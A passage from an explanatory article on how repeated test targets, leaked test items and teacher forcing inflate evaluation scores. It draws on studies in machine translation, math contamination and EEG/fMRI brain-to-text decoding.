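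For a score that averages over test items, such as exact match, the effect of repeated targets follows directly. Let r be the repeat rate, S_rep the average score on items with repeated targets and S_new the average on items with new ones. The overall score is

S = r·S_rep + (1 − r)·S_new

and it exceeds the score on new targets by

S − S_new = r·(S_rep − S_new)

*The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) uses an equation of the same form to describe how duplicated source files bias an average score.

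A small group of items can contribute much of a model's score. Tao and colleagues found that 479 of the 3,000 CommitGen test messages were either written by bots or too trivial to describe the change. One neural model scored 94.43 on these and 19.09 on the rest, using a smoothed version of BLEU. Weighting the two scores by their shares of the test set, 16 and 84 per cent, gives 31.1, in line with the model's score of 31.11 on the whole set. The bot and trivial messages therefore supplied nearly half of the score. Tao and colleagues selected them for their content, not because they were repeated, but repeated messages with high scores would raise the overall score in the same way.

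The model does not have to recall every repeated target for the inflation to be large. Suppose it recalls a repeated target with probability q and otherwise does as well as on a new one. For exact match, S_rep is then q + (1 − q)·S_new, and the inflation is

r·q·(1 − S_new)

With three rows per target and an 80 per cent training share, r is 0.96. A model that gets 20 per cent of new targets right and recalls half of the repeated ones would score 58 per cent. Recall raises the score most on hard tasks, where the factor 1 − S_new is larger because there are more wrong answers to replace.

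A high repeat rate can have little effect on the score if recall adds little. To test the emoji summaries, Sadab and Sakhawat trained a simple classifier to predict a sentence's emotion from its emojis. Each sentence had eight rows, so in a row-by-row split nearly every test row had a match in training. That split gave a macro-F1 score (an accuracy measure that weights all the emotions equally) of 0.630, compared with 0.598 when all eight rows stayed together, an inflation of about 3 points. When they varied the training share from 50 to 90 per cent, the inflation stayed between 1.7 and 2.3 points. One would expect this from the formula, because with eight rows per sentence the repeat rate is above 99 per cent throughout that range.

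The effect was much larger in a study of German speech recognition. In *Robustness of end-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition Models*, Agarwal and Zesch (2021) trained the DeepSpeech recogniser on TUDA-De, a corpus with 184 hours of recordings but only 7 hours of distinct material. The word error rate (the number of word errors divided by the number of words in the reference) was 14.9 per cent with a random split and 66.9 per cent when no sentence appeared in both the training and test sets. In another corpus, which had no repeated sentences, the rate barely changed (17.5 and 17.1 per cent).

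Part of the difference on TUDA-De probably comes from the audio, because five microphones recorded each reading and a random split puts almost identical recordings in both the training and test sets. But Agarwal and Zesch ran two further tests with no test speakers in the training set. The error rate was 37.2 per cent when sentences could repeat and 74.1 per cent when they could not, so repeated sentences seem to have helped a great deal even when a new person read them.

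### How a stronger memoriser can take first place

Repeated targets can change how models rank, because some models recall training outputs better than others. For example, if model A gets 40 per cent of new targets and 60 per cent of repeated targets exactly right, while model B gets 30 and 90 per cent, B scores higher overall when more than a quarter of the test targets are repeated, even though A does better on new ones.

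| Repeat rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 30% |
| 25% | 45% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 56% | 78% |

Model A scores higher on new targets, but B scores higher overall once the repeat rate r passes 25 per cent. In general, the two models tie when r = a/(a + b), where a is A's lead on new targets and b is B's lead on repeated ones. Here a is 10 and b is 30, so they tie at 10/(10 + 30), or 25 per cent. If two models are nearly equal on new targets, even a low repeat rate can reverse their order.

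Such reversals happen in practice. In the emoji benchmark, Mistral-Large ranked first with the row-by-row split, and Gemma-3-27B ranked first when the rows for each sentence stayed together. Tao and colleagues compared NNGen, which copies the commit message of the most similar code change in the training set, with a neural model called PtrGNCMsg. When they split the changes at random, NNGen led by 17.82 to 16.74 on their smoothed BLEU score, averaged over five programming languages. When they split by project, both scores fell and PtrGNCMsg led by 8.61 to 5.97. PtrGNCMsg also led when they trained on older changes and tested on newer ones. A new project has unfamiliar names and habits as well as fewer repeated messages, so the loss of repeats may explain only part of the reversal.

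The effect of duplicates can also depend on model size. Allamanis trained small language models on JavaScript files and increased the size of the vectors they used to represent code. As the models grew, the gap widened between their accuracy on a test set with near-duplicates of training files and their accuracy on one without. A comparison on duplicated data therefore favours the larger model and may overstate how much the extra capacity helps with new code.

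### Corpus BLEU pools its counts

The formula for S applies only roughly to BLEU, because most papers calculate BLEU from counts pooled over the whole test set, not as an average over items. Pooling is also the default in the scoring program SacreBLEU. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, checked 345 papers and found only one that averaged sentence-level BLEU scores.

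In a hypothetical test set of ten items, every output and target is 20 tokens long, so there is no brevity penalty. The model reproduces three targets exactly. On the other seven, its precisions for runs of one to four tokens are 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.02. The geometric mean of these precisions gives a BLEU-4 score of 8.8 out of 100 for those seven items.

For single tokens, the three copied items contribute 60 matches out of 60 and the other seven contribute 56 out of 140, so the pooled precision is 116/200 = 0.58. The longer runs work the same way:

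| Length of run | Precision on the seven new items | Precision on all ten | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.40 | 0.580 | 1.45 times |
| 2 tokens | 0.15 | 0.405 | 2.7 times |
| 3 tokens | 0.05 | 0.335 | 6.7 times |
| 4 tokens | 0.02 | 0.314 | 15.7 times |

The geometric mean of the pooled precisions gives a BLEU-4 score of 39.6. Averaging the individual item scores, 100 for each copied item and 8.8 for each of the others, would give 36.2. Even one exact copy among the ten items would raise BLEU-4 from 8.8 to 20.7.

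BLEU-1, which uses only single tokens, rises from 40 to 58 in this example, while BLEU-4 becomes 4.5 times as high. A model that writes a new sentence often gets individual words right because many are common, but it rarely produces the same four words in a row as the reference. An exact copy matches at every length, so it adds most to the precision for longer sequences, where the model had few matches. BLEU-4 combines the precisions using a geometric mean, so these large proportional gains raise the final score sharply. If a paper reports a BLEU-4 score surprisingly close to BLEU-1, one possible reason is that a few outputs are exact copies and the rest are poor.

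Allamanis found a similar pattern in code completion. With near-duplicate files in both the training and test sets, the share of tokens a model predicted correctly rose from 49.1 to 55.1 per cent. It rose more for identifiers, the names that programmers give to variables and functions, from 8.6 to 17.7 per cent, because a model can recall names that would be hard to guess in new code.

Pooling can inflate the score less than a simple average would, because short targets carry little weight. If the three copied outputs in the example were stock phrases of five tokens each, they would contain only six of the 125 four-token runs in the test set, and BLEU-4 would be 16.6, below the simple average of 36.2. A dataset with many short repeated targets can therefore have a high repeat rate but a modest increase in corpus BLEU, while exact match rises much more.

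Without smoothing, a three-word message scores zero on sentence-level BLEU even if the model reproduces it perfectly, because it contains no four-word sequence. Tao and colleagues found that over 17 per cent of the messages in their own dataset had fewer than five tokens. The same memorised outputs can therefore score very differently depending on whether an evaluation pools the counts across messages and whether it smooths them.

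### Why the gap is not all memorisation

The difference S_rep − S_new compares different test items, and repeated targets may be easier or harder for other reasons. Stock phrases, for example, tend to be short and predictable. Let S* be the score that the model would have had on the same repeated items if its training data had not included their targets. The inflation then splits into two parts:

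r·(S_rep − S_new) = r·(S_rep − S*) + r·(S* − S_new)

The S_rep − S* term comes from training on the targets, and the S* − S_new term comes from differences in difficulty. Suppose half the test targets are repeated, S_rep is 80, S_new is 40 and S* is 65. The overall score is 20 points above the score on new targets, but only 7.5 of those points come from training on the repeated targets.

The difficulty part can also be negative, as it was in the Persian speech corpus. The table gives word error rates, so lower is better:

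| Model | Trained on this corpus? | All test recordings | Recordings of new sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | No | 19.89% | 18.67% |
| MMS-1B-all | No | 23.09% | 21.73% |
| Whisper small, trained on another Persian corpus | No | 27.02% | 24.96% |
| Whisper small, trained on this corpus | Yes | 11.69% | 10.66% |

All four models had lower error rates on the new sentences than on the repeated ones. Three of them had not trained on the corpus, so the new sentences were evidently easier. If the fourth model had relied on recall for the repeated sentences, its error rate should have dropped less on the new ones than the other models' did. It dropped slightly more, by 9 per cent compared with 6 to 8 per cent. A repeat rate of 63.8 per cent therefore did not visibly inflate the fourth model's score after three epochs, though this result comes from a single training run.

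The Persian result is very different from the German one. The number of training copies may explain some of the difference, since the German corpus had about 26 hours of recordings for every hour of distinct material, while the Persian corpus had fewer than two recordings per sentence. But neither study tested this explanation, and the two used different models.

Keeping the test items fixed and changing only the training data gives a cleaner measure of the effect of training on the targets. Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *E-Waste-Bench*, did this for a classifier that identifies computer hardware in photographs. They define the leakage rate as the share of test images with a near-duplicate in the training set, and calculate that a random split of their images would give a rate of 75 per cent. They started from a split with no leakage and added near-duplicates of test images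 to the training set until the rate reached 37 per cent.

Accuracy rose by less than 0.1 percentage points when human annotators had labelled the test images. It rose by 3.0 points, or about 8 points on the affected images, when the test labels came from the same AI models that had labelled the training images. Lobandi and colleagues explain that a classifier that has memorised a near-duplicate repeats its training label, right or wrong, which earns credit only if the test label contains the same mistakes. An exactly repeated text target is like the AI-labelled case. The test reference is the text the model trained on, including any errors, so a perfect copy gets full marks.

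## Experiments that plant test items in training data

Because repeated and new targets can differ in difficulty, the clearest evidence of recall comes from planting test items in the training data, much as Lobandi and colleagues did with near-duplicate photographs. With text, researchers train one model with the planted items and another without them, then give both the same test, so any difference beyond chance comes from the planted text.

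These experiments can plant a test item's input alone, its target alone, both as a pair, or both in separate places. A repeated target, such as the boat sentence, is slightly different because it appears in training with a different input. Most planting experiments use pretraining data and don't test this case, so their results need some interpretation before they can be applied to it.

### Source, target or both in machine translation

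Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, compared these options for translation. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens of multilingual text. The test sentences came from the 2023 round of WMT, a yearly translation competition. They first searched the training data for the test sentences and dropped about a tenth of the test items, because most of the source or the translation was already there. They then resumed training from saved checkpoints of the clean models, with 1, 10 or 100 copies of each remaining item mixed in.

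In the paired condition, the planted text had the same format as the test prompt, with each sentence after the name of its language. This raised scores by up to 30 BLEU points for the larger model and by 8 or 9 for the smaller one. In the other two conditions, the planted text was a bare source sentence or a bare translation. The table gives the average change in BLEU over 13 translation directions when the items went in late, about 90 per cent of the way through training:

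| Model | Copies | Source alone | Target alone | Both as a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion | 10 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +3.4 |
| 1 billion | 100 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +5.2 |
| 8 billion | 1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +2.0 |
| 8 billion | 10 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +8.0 |
| 8 billion | 100 | −0.3 | +1.1 | +14.6 |

Planting only the source text of test items in the training data had no effect on translation scores, and planting only the target text had very little. The largest effect of target text alone on the 8-billion-parameter model was from English into Czech, where 100 copies raised BLEU from 22.7 to 26.0. Planting 100 copies of the source and target text as pairs raised it to 44.9.

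Some of these gains may come from better translation, because the planted sentences are good training material. Kocyigit and colleagues therefore also tested the models on the 2024 round of WMT, which they had not planted. In the five directions with results for both years, 100 pairs raised the larger model's BLEU by an average of 13.8 points on the planted test and 2.9 on the clean one. The target alone raised it by 0.9 on both. Most of the gain on the clean test came from Japanese, and without Japanese the figures are 1.3 and 0.4. Recalling bare targets therefore added about one point at most, and that estimate is uncertain because each condition had only one training run.

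They also planted the source and the translation as separate examples. With one copy of each, this inflated scores more than planting the translation alone but less than planting the two as a formatted pair. The effect was larger when both sentences were in the same training batch. The model can apparently learn some connection between the two even when they aren't formatted as a pair.

In *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched the public pretraining data of two large models, LLaMA and StarCoder, for code and descriptions to use as test items in programming tasks. For comparison, they made altered versions with renamed variables and functions. The models did no better on the originals than on the altered versions when only the input or only the output had been in the pretraining data. When the two had occurred together, the models scored about 6 to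 22 per cent higher on the originals.

So seeing a target on its own in training is not enough. The model may have stored the sentence, but training has not connected it to the test input. In fine-tuning, by contrast, every copy of a target follows an input for the same task.

### One target, many source languages

FLORES-200 is a translation benchmark that contains the same sentences in about 200 languages, so each English sentence can be the target translation for a source sentence in any of the other languages. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 997 of these sentences to test Bloomz, a multilingual model that had FLORES in its fine-tuning data. It compared Bloomz with Llama 3.1, which has no reported training on FLORES.

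Bloomz scored between 40 and 90 BLEU when translating into eight of the 15 languages tested. It scored 87.6 from English into Tamil. On two other test sets it scored only 0.1 and 0.8, so it could barely translate into Tamil. It also scored above 10 BLEU when translating from Ewe and Maori, which it had not been trained on, into a few languages.

The documentation for Bloomz doesn't specify which translation directions the model was trained on, so some of the test pairs may have been in its training data. To control which pairs the model had seen, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama for three epochs on FLORES pairs between English and ten other languages, then tested it on directions without English, such as German to Tamil. The Tamil targets were in the training data, but only as translations of English sentences.

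BLEU rose by up to 16 points in most of these unseen directions, though not into Vietnamese or Swahili. But COMET, a neural measure of whether a translation has the right meaning, fell in every direction except into Maori and Xhosa. A developer who looked only at BLEU would have mistaken this result for an improvement. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model recalled some sentences exactly and translated the others worse.

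Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a row-by-row split, and it shows that a model can recall a target from an input that training never paired with it. The match is imperfect because the model had also trained on the German sentences, as translations to and from English, whereas the test recording in the brain example is entirely new.

### What the model needs as a cue

Tan and colleagues also changed the inputs to see what would still trigger recall. In one test, they had Llama translate Portuguese sentences into other languages and gave the results to Bloomz to translate into Tamil. These inputs had the same meaning as the original FLORES sentences but different wording. In another, they had Llama paraphrase the originals. The results for Vietnamese were:

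| Input | Overlap with original input (BLEU) | Bloomz's score into Tamil (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Translated from Portuguese | 30.8 | 79.4 |
| Paraphrased | 62.6 | 62.2 |

The paraphrases shared more wording with the original sentences but triggered less recall, so similar wording cannot fully explain the recall. Some inputs with almost no measurable overlap still produced scores of 20 to 60. Tan and colleagues read a sample of the poor translations and noticed that many had kept names and numbers from the original. Translations from Bambara, which were often unrelated to the original sentence, triggered hardly any recall.

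They then replaced the named entities in the inputs, which here included dates and numbers as well as people and places. Replacing one per sentence lowered Bloomz's score by 5 to 10 BLEU points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 10 to 20. Llama's score also fell, by an average of about 5 and 10 points respectively. A drop was expected because the reference translations still had the original entities, so even a correct translation of the new input would lose points. The drop caused by weaker recall is therefore smaller than Bloomz's total drop, perhaps ten points at most. Named entities seem to help a model recall a stored sentence, but Bloomz could evidently use other details too.

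An older study found that a model can reproduce a memorised output from only part of the input. Raunak and Menezes (2022), in *Finding Memo*, trained an English-German translation model on 48 million sentence pairs and counted a pair as memorised if the model produced the exact training translation from no more than the first three quarters of the source. One example was "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses", whose faulty reference translation covers only the question. The model gave the same German output when "University" replaced "Spanish".

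Across 520 memorised pairs, the output stayed the same after 52 per cent of word changes near the end of the source sentence, 17 per cent of changes nearer the beginning and 8 per cent of changes to the first word. The test had selected sentences for which the model could produce the output without seeing the ending, so the 52 per cent figure is partly a result of the method. The effect of the first word is more informative, and even putting an exclamation mark before it produced a new translation for 65 per cent of the pairs.

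A model therefore seems to recall a stored sentence only when the input distinguishes it from the others, and a few details can be enough. When a target is repeated, the risk of recall depends on whether its inputs share such details. For example, two translations of a sentence about Peru both mention Peru, but two people's brain recordings for the same sentence may have much less in common. Researchers can investigate this by scrambling the recordings.

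### Copies, length and temperature

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied longer outputs in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They planted the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, in the pretraining data of models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. The number of copies ranged from zero to 3,162. They scored each model by the share of its generated solutions that had a correct final answer.

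With up to ten copies, the models did about as badly as those trained on clean data. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly 100 per cent. A single copy considerably reduced the loss on the test solutions, so memorisation began at far fewer copies than it took to affect the answers. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. A threshold of 100 copies should not be applied to other datasets, because those copies made up about 2 per cent of the largest model's training tokens and 20 per cent of the smallest one's.

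The models had not learned to solve the problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the questions or changed the numbers, no model scored above 0.04 per cent, even with 316 copies in training. Bloomz, by contrast, recalled translations from reworded inputs. Bloomz is at least 20 times as large, and FLORES gives each target many possible inputs, while each MATH solution had only one. Training on several inputs for the same target may make that target easier to recall from new inputs, but neither study tested this.

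Longer solutions were harder to recall, especially at higher sampling temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and a temperature of zero gives greedy decoding. Length made almost no difference when there were many copies and the temperature was low. For the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45 per cent on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100 per cent on solutions of about 400.

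Schaeffer and colleagues explain this using the loss at each position in a solution, measured with teacher forcing. For most of their models, the loss at token t was roughly

Lₜ = E + A·t^(−α)

so later tokens were easier to predict, down to a minimum loss of E. At a temperature of 1, the chance of reproducing all T tokens is

P(T) = exp(−Σₜ Lₜ)

If E is 0.01, this chance is below 2 per cent for a solution of 400 tokens, because the small risk of an error at each token adds up. If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the later tokens become certain so quickly that the total loss levels off. The model then has a fair chance of reproducing even a very long solution. A higher temperature makes the later tokens less certain and can make a full reproduction unlikely again.

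Schaeffer and colleagues call high-temperature sampling a "truth serum" because it removed most of the benefit of memorisation. However, their models could solve hardly any MATH problems without the planted copies, so the experiment doesn't show how temperature affects a model that can both recall solutions and work them out. Many repeated targets are also much shorter than MATH solutions, and even a temperature of 1 may do little to prevent recall of a seven-word sentence.

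Further training on new web text weakened the effect of the planted copies. Fine-tuning on the separate MATH training set lowered the test-set loss for models with fewer than ten planted copies, made no difference at ten, and raised the loss for models with more. But it also lowered the loss on problems with new numbers in 14 of 17 conditions, so the heavily contaminated models were apparently learning something useful while forgetting the stored solutions. A test score can therefore fall after fine-tuning because the model recalls fewer solutions, even if it is otherwise improving.

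### Reworded items in fine-tuning data

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, planted items during fine-tuning to study semantic duplicates, which pose the same task as a test item or share its underlying logic but use different words. Their main experiment used 250 murder mysteries from the MuSR benchmark. Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing is right about half the time.

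They divided the mysteries into a seen half and an unseen half, then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples for ten epochs. The clean condition had no mysteries. In the semantic condition, 500 of the examples were rewritten versions of the seen mysteries, four for each. In the exact condition, these 500 were word-for-word copies. The accuracy after the tenth epoch was:

| Model | Test items | Clean | Semantic | Exact |
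|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Seen | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Unseen | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Seen | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Unseen | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Seen | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Unseen | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

With exact copies, accuracy was 24 to 34 points higher on seen items than on unseen ones. The two halves were about equally hard for the clean models, so nearly all of this gap comes from training on the items. With semantic duplicates, the gap was only 3 to 7 points.

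The semantic duplicates also raised accuracy on unseen items by 10 to 11 points over the clean condition. Recalled answers cannot explain this, because neither those mysteries nor rewritten versions of them were in the fine-tuning data. Spiesberger and colleagues call it shallow generalisation, meaning that the improvement extends to other items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Their evidence that it is shallow is fairly weak. Olmo did not improve on another set of detective puzzles, but it scored close to chance on them, and Qwen3 improved slightly. In a separate experiment, semantic duplicates from one set of Python exercises raised accuracy on another set from 55.3 to 67.0 per cent.

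Some of the gain on unseen items seems to be real, though narrow, learning. The planted texts are other mysteries of the same type as the unseen items, with worked answers, so a model that trains on them can learn how such stories are built and which clues matter. Fine-tuning is meant to teach this, and it would suit a developer who needs a model for exactly these mysteries. The score misleads only if readers take it as a measure of general reasoning. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that narrow learning may be useful in practice, but want developers to be open about relying on it.

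The Olmo result also warrants some caution because the clean and semantic conditions did not differ on unseen items after five epochs, and part of the later gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4 to 51.0 per cent.

### From pretraining to a small fine-tuning dataset

Planted text probably has a stronger effect in fine-tuning than in pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually comes last, which leaves less later training to weaken the memory. In the translation study, planting 100 copies early in pretraining raised the larger model's German-English score to about 70 BLEU, but the score had dropped to about 40 after another 100,000 training steps. Fine-tuning targets also make up a large share of a small dataset, and the model sees them again in every epoch, in the same format as the test.

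Kocyigit and colleagues planted the test input together with its target, which is a more direct leak than a target with some other input. Their gain of up to 30 BLEU points therefore doesn't estimate what a random split would add. The near-zero result for targets alone doesn't estimate it either, because those targets had no inputs at all. Llama's gains in unseen translation directions are better evidence about the effect of repeated targets, although they come from one model and one benchmark.

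Test items leaked in pretraining can also affect a fine-tuned model's scores. Yang and colleagues planted test pairs in the pretraining data of two small models. Without fine-tuning, the pairs raised the BLEU score of one of them, a small GPT-2, on code summaries by 18 to 36 per cent. Some of this advantage remained after fine-tuning on a small dataset, but the pairs had no significant effect on the models' scores after 50 epochs of fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples. A developer with only a few thousand examples therefore cannot count on fine-tuning to erase test items that the model memorised in pretraining.

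## Brain-to-text decoding: the same sentences heard by many people

The boat sentence illustrates a real research problem. Paralysis can take away a person's speech but leave their language skills intact, and researchers hope to restore communication by turning brain activity into text. The most accurate systems require surgery to place electrodes inside the skull, so many groups work with recordings from outside it.

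In *UniCoRN*, Xi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reported a BLEU-4 score of 34.8 out of 100 for decoding text from brain scans, and compared their results with machine translation scores such as 46.4 from English into French. When they tested the same model on stories that were not in its training data, BLEU-4 was 0.5.

### From a recording to a sentence

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp hundreds of times a second. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in the brain and produces an image every second or two. The participant reads or hears a text during the recording, and that text becomes the decoder's target.

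Many decoders follow a design that Wang and Ji (2021) introduced in *Open Vocabulary Electroencephalography-To-Text Decoding and Zero-shot Sentiment Classification*. An encoder, which starts from random weights, converts the EEG signal for each word into a vector. BART, a pretrained language model, takes these vectors in place of its usual word vectors and generates the sentence. Wang and Ji compare this to translation, with the recording as the foreign-language sentence. Pretraining has already trained BART to produce fluent English, so it can do so even if the encoder's vectors carry no information.

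UniCoRN, Xi and colleagues' model, also uses BART, but its encoder first learns to reconstruct recordings. For fMRI, each input is ten consecutive images, and the target is the passage the participant heard while they were being recorded.

Most of the studies below use one of two datasets. Narratives contains fMRI recordings of 345 people, who each listened to one or more of 27 spoken stories. ZuCo contains EEG recordings of people reading sentences from film reviews and Wikipedia, with 12 people in its first version and 18 in its second. Xi and colleagues used 10,258 recordings of 1,107 sentences from the first version, or about nine recordings per sentence. Feng, Feng and Qin (2023) combined the two versions in *Semantic-aware Contrastive Learning for Electroencephalography-to-Text Generation with Curriculum Learning* and had nearly 14 training recordings per sentence.

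### Holding out people doesn't hold out text

Brains differ, so researchers may split the data by person to check whether a decoder works on someone new. But as with the speakers in the Persian corpus, any text heard by people on both sides of the split is then a target in both the training and test sets. The Narratives dataset averages at least a dozen listeners per story, so splitting it by person leaves little or no new text to test on.

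The effect was already visible in the results of Xi and colleagues, who tried five ways of splitting Narratives:

| Split | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| By person | 66.1 | 37.8 |
| Recordings at random | 65.6 | 39.7 |
| Starting points at random | 62.9 | 34.8 |
| Later part of each story held out | 28.2 | 1.8 |
| By story | 26.3 | 0.5 |

Xi and colleagues suggested that the model did poorly in the last two cases because the test text contained word combinations that were not in the training data. They also took the high score on new people as a sign that UniCoRN can handle differences between brains. Repeated text is a simpler explanation, since the first three splits all put test text in the training set and the last two put little or none there.

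They called the result for random starting points an anomaly because they believed that this split also kept the training and test text apart. But each passage covers ten images, so two passages that start one image apart share about nine tenths of their text. This is the overlapping-window problem again, and the headline score of 34.8 comes from this split. When Xi and colleagues shortened the passages to a single image, which removes the overlap, BLEU-4 fell to 1.1. The short length probably contributed to that drop too, because a few words of text offer little chance of a four-word match. The score also fell for passages longer than ten images, even though these overlap more.

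### New text and shuffled recordings

Yin and colleagues tested how much these splits inflate the scores. They retrained UniCoRN and Wang and Ji's model on several splits, including a new one whose test set shares no people or texts with its training set. They scored each model on its own test set and on an extra test set of new people and texts. They also scored each model after randomly shuffling the recordings. A model that really decodes brain activity should do about as well on the extra set as on its own test set, and much worse with shuffled recordings.

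The table gives the BLEU-1 scores of UniCoRN on Narratives:

| Split | Test text also in training? | Own test set | Extra test set | Shuffled recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By person | All | 49.6 | 18.4 | 47.4 |
| Recordings at random | All | 50.2 | 17.0 | 48.5 |
| At random within each story | Nearly all | 49.6 | 17.2 | 50.2 |
| By continuous stretch of each story | A little, where stretches meet | 28.9 | 21.8 | 24.8 |
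| By story | None | 26.4 | 23.3 | 20.2 |
| By person and story | None | 22.8 | 21.6 | 18.2 |

When the data were split by person, the model lost 31 points on new text but only 2 when its recordings were shuffled. Almost all of its advantage therefore came from having trained on the text, and very little from the recordings. When Yin and colleagues separated both people and stories, the extra set made little difference, and shuffling lowered the score by 4.6 points, so the model may have used the recordings slightly.

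The inflation was greater for longer matches, as expected from the way BLEU combines its precisions. BLEU-1 was about twice as high with the random split as with the cleanest one, but BLEU-4 was more than 30 times as high (15.6 against 0.5).

Results on ZuCo were similar. When the data was split by person, UniCoRN had a BLEU-1 of 58.1 on its own test set, 18.5 on the extra set and 59.2 with shuffled recordings. When the split kept both people and sentences separate, the scores were 23.3, 22.9 and 19.4. Wang and Ji's model scored 51.2 on its own test set and 17.4 on the extra set under the first split, and 24.5 and 23.7 under the second.

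Yin and colleagues conclude that all the earlier splits are wrong because each one shares either people or text between the training and test sets. Judging by their results, shared text seems to inflate scores much more than shared people. The split by story lets the same people appear in both sets, yet it scored only 3.6 points higher than the cleanest split. The model trained on the story split also did slightly better on the extra test set, perhaps because it had more training data. A developer who wants to know how a decoder will work on new people still has to hold people out.

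The "text stimuli leakage rate" in the same paper is different from the repeat rate. For ZuCo, its formula in effect divides the number of test recordings of a sentence by the number of training recordings. A random split with 80 per cent of the data for training and 10 per cent for testing has about one test recording for every eight training recordings, so the leakage rate is about 12.5 per cent even if every test sentence is also in the training set. Yin and colleagues report 13.1 per cent for this split and 22.5 per cent for the split by person. With nine recordings per sentence, the formula for the chance of a repeat gives a repeat rate above 99.99 per cent for the random split.

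### A validation set that never says stop

Training sentences repeated in the validation set can also lead developers to train a model for too long, because the validation score keeps rising as the model memorises them.

To see whether longer training would keep paying off, Yin and colleagues trained a variant of UniCoRN on Narratives with a lower learning rate and more epochs. Its BLEU-1 scores on the test set were:

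| Split | 20 epochs | 30 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| By person | 50.2 | 55.5 |
| Recordings at random | 72.4 | 72.8 |
| At random within each story | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| By continuous stretch of each story | 32.2 | 32.2 |
| By story | 25.9 | 25.9 |

Scores were still rising after 20 epochs when text was repeated, but were identical at 20 and 30 epochs when little or none was, presumably because the best checkpoint came earlier. On ZuCo, training for 80 epochs instead of 50 raised the score of Wang and Ji's model from 51.2 to 63.3 when the data was split by person. Yin and colleagues also list a ZuCo split that did not improve with longer training. They label it as the random split within each story, but that split leaked text and scored about 50 in their main comparison. The score listed here is about 23, which suggests that they meant the clean split.

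Having the same people in the training and validation sets caused a similar problem for UniCoRN's encoder, which is first trained on recordings alone. On Narratives, the encoder's validation loss kept falling during long training if the validation recordings came from people in the training set, but if they came from new people, it reached its minimum within a few epochs and then rose. On ZuCo, the loss kept falling whichever split was used, so it didn't help determine when to stop training.

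The models from leaky splits also did worse on new text. On the extra Narratives test set, models from the three splits with fully or almost fully repeated text had BLEU-1 scores between 17.0 and 18.4. The model from the cleanest split scored 21.6, even though that split discards some recordings. The lower scores are close to the 18.2 that the cleanest model reached with shuffled recordings, so the leaky models may have got almost nothing from the brain data. Late stopping is a likely cause, because a leaky split should give the model at least as much text to learn from. Yin and colleagues did not test this directly, for example by using a clean validation set to choose checkpoints from a leaky run.

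### Teacher forcing raises scores without any repeats

Yin and colleagues computed their main scores with teacher forcing. An appendix compares them with the scores of the same models running freely:

| Dataset and model | Split | BLEU-1 with teacher forcing | BLEU-1 running freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narratives, UniCoRN | By person | 49.6 | 33.8 |
| Narratives, UniCoRN | By person and text | 22.8 | 16.9 |
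| ZuCo, UniCoRN | By person | 58.1 | 19.5 |
| ZuCo, UniCoRN | By person and text | 23.3 | 14.0 |
| ZuCo, Wang and Ji's model | By person | 51.2 | 22.0 |
| ZuCo, Wang and Ji's model | By person and text | 24.5 | 13.5 |

Repeated text raised the score in every case, but on ZuCo most of the inflation depended on teacher forcing. For UniCoRN, the gap between the two splits shrank from 35 points to 5 when the model ran freely, without teacher forcing. This is probably because, without the correct opening words, the model has to select the memorised sentence using the EEG recording, which it seems to do badly. On Narratives, a gap of 17 points remained. The fMRI recordings may have helped the model find the right passage, but Yin and colleagues report no free-running scores with shuffled recordings, which would have tested this.

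Teacher forcing can produce high scores even if no test sentence occurs in the training set. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, split ZuCo by unique sentence and trained Wang and Ji's model on either EEG or random numbers. They then tested each version on both kinds of input:

| Trained on | Tested on | BLEU-1 with teacher forcing | BLEU-1 running freely |
|---|---|---|---|
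| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 |

The kind of input made almost no difference to the score, while teacher forcing nearly tripled it. Jo and colleagues got similar results when they replaced BART with two other pretrained models, Pegasus and T5. The largest advantage for real EEG was about one point, for T5 without teacher forcing.

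A model can score 39 on noise because many single words are easy to guess from the correct words before them. One test sentence was "It's not a particularly good film, but neither is it a monsterous one." With teacher forcing, the model trained and run on noise produced "'s a a bad good movie, but it is it bad bad. one." The EEG model produced the same output, and Wang and Ji had printed a nearly identical one as an example of decoding. They had also been encouraged that their model could produce names such as "George W. Bush". That is much less surprising if the model receives "President George" from the correct text and has to supply only the rest.

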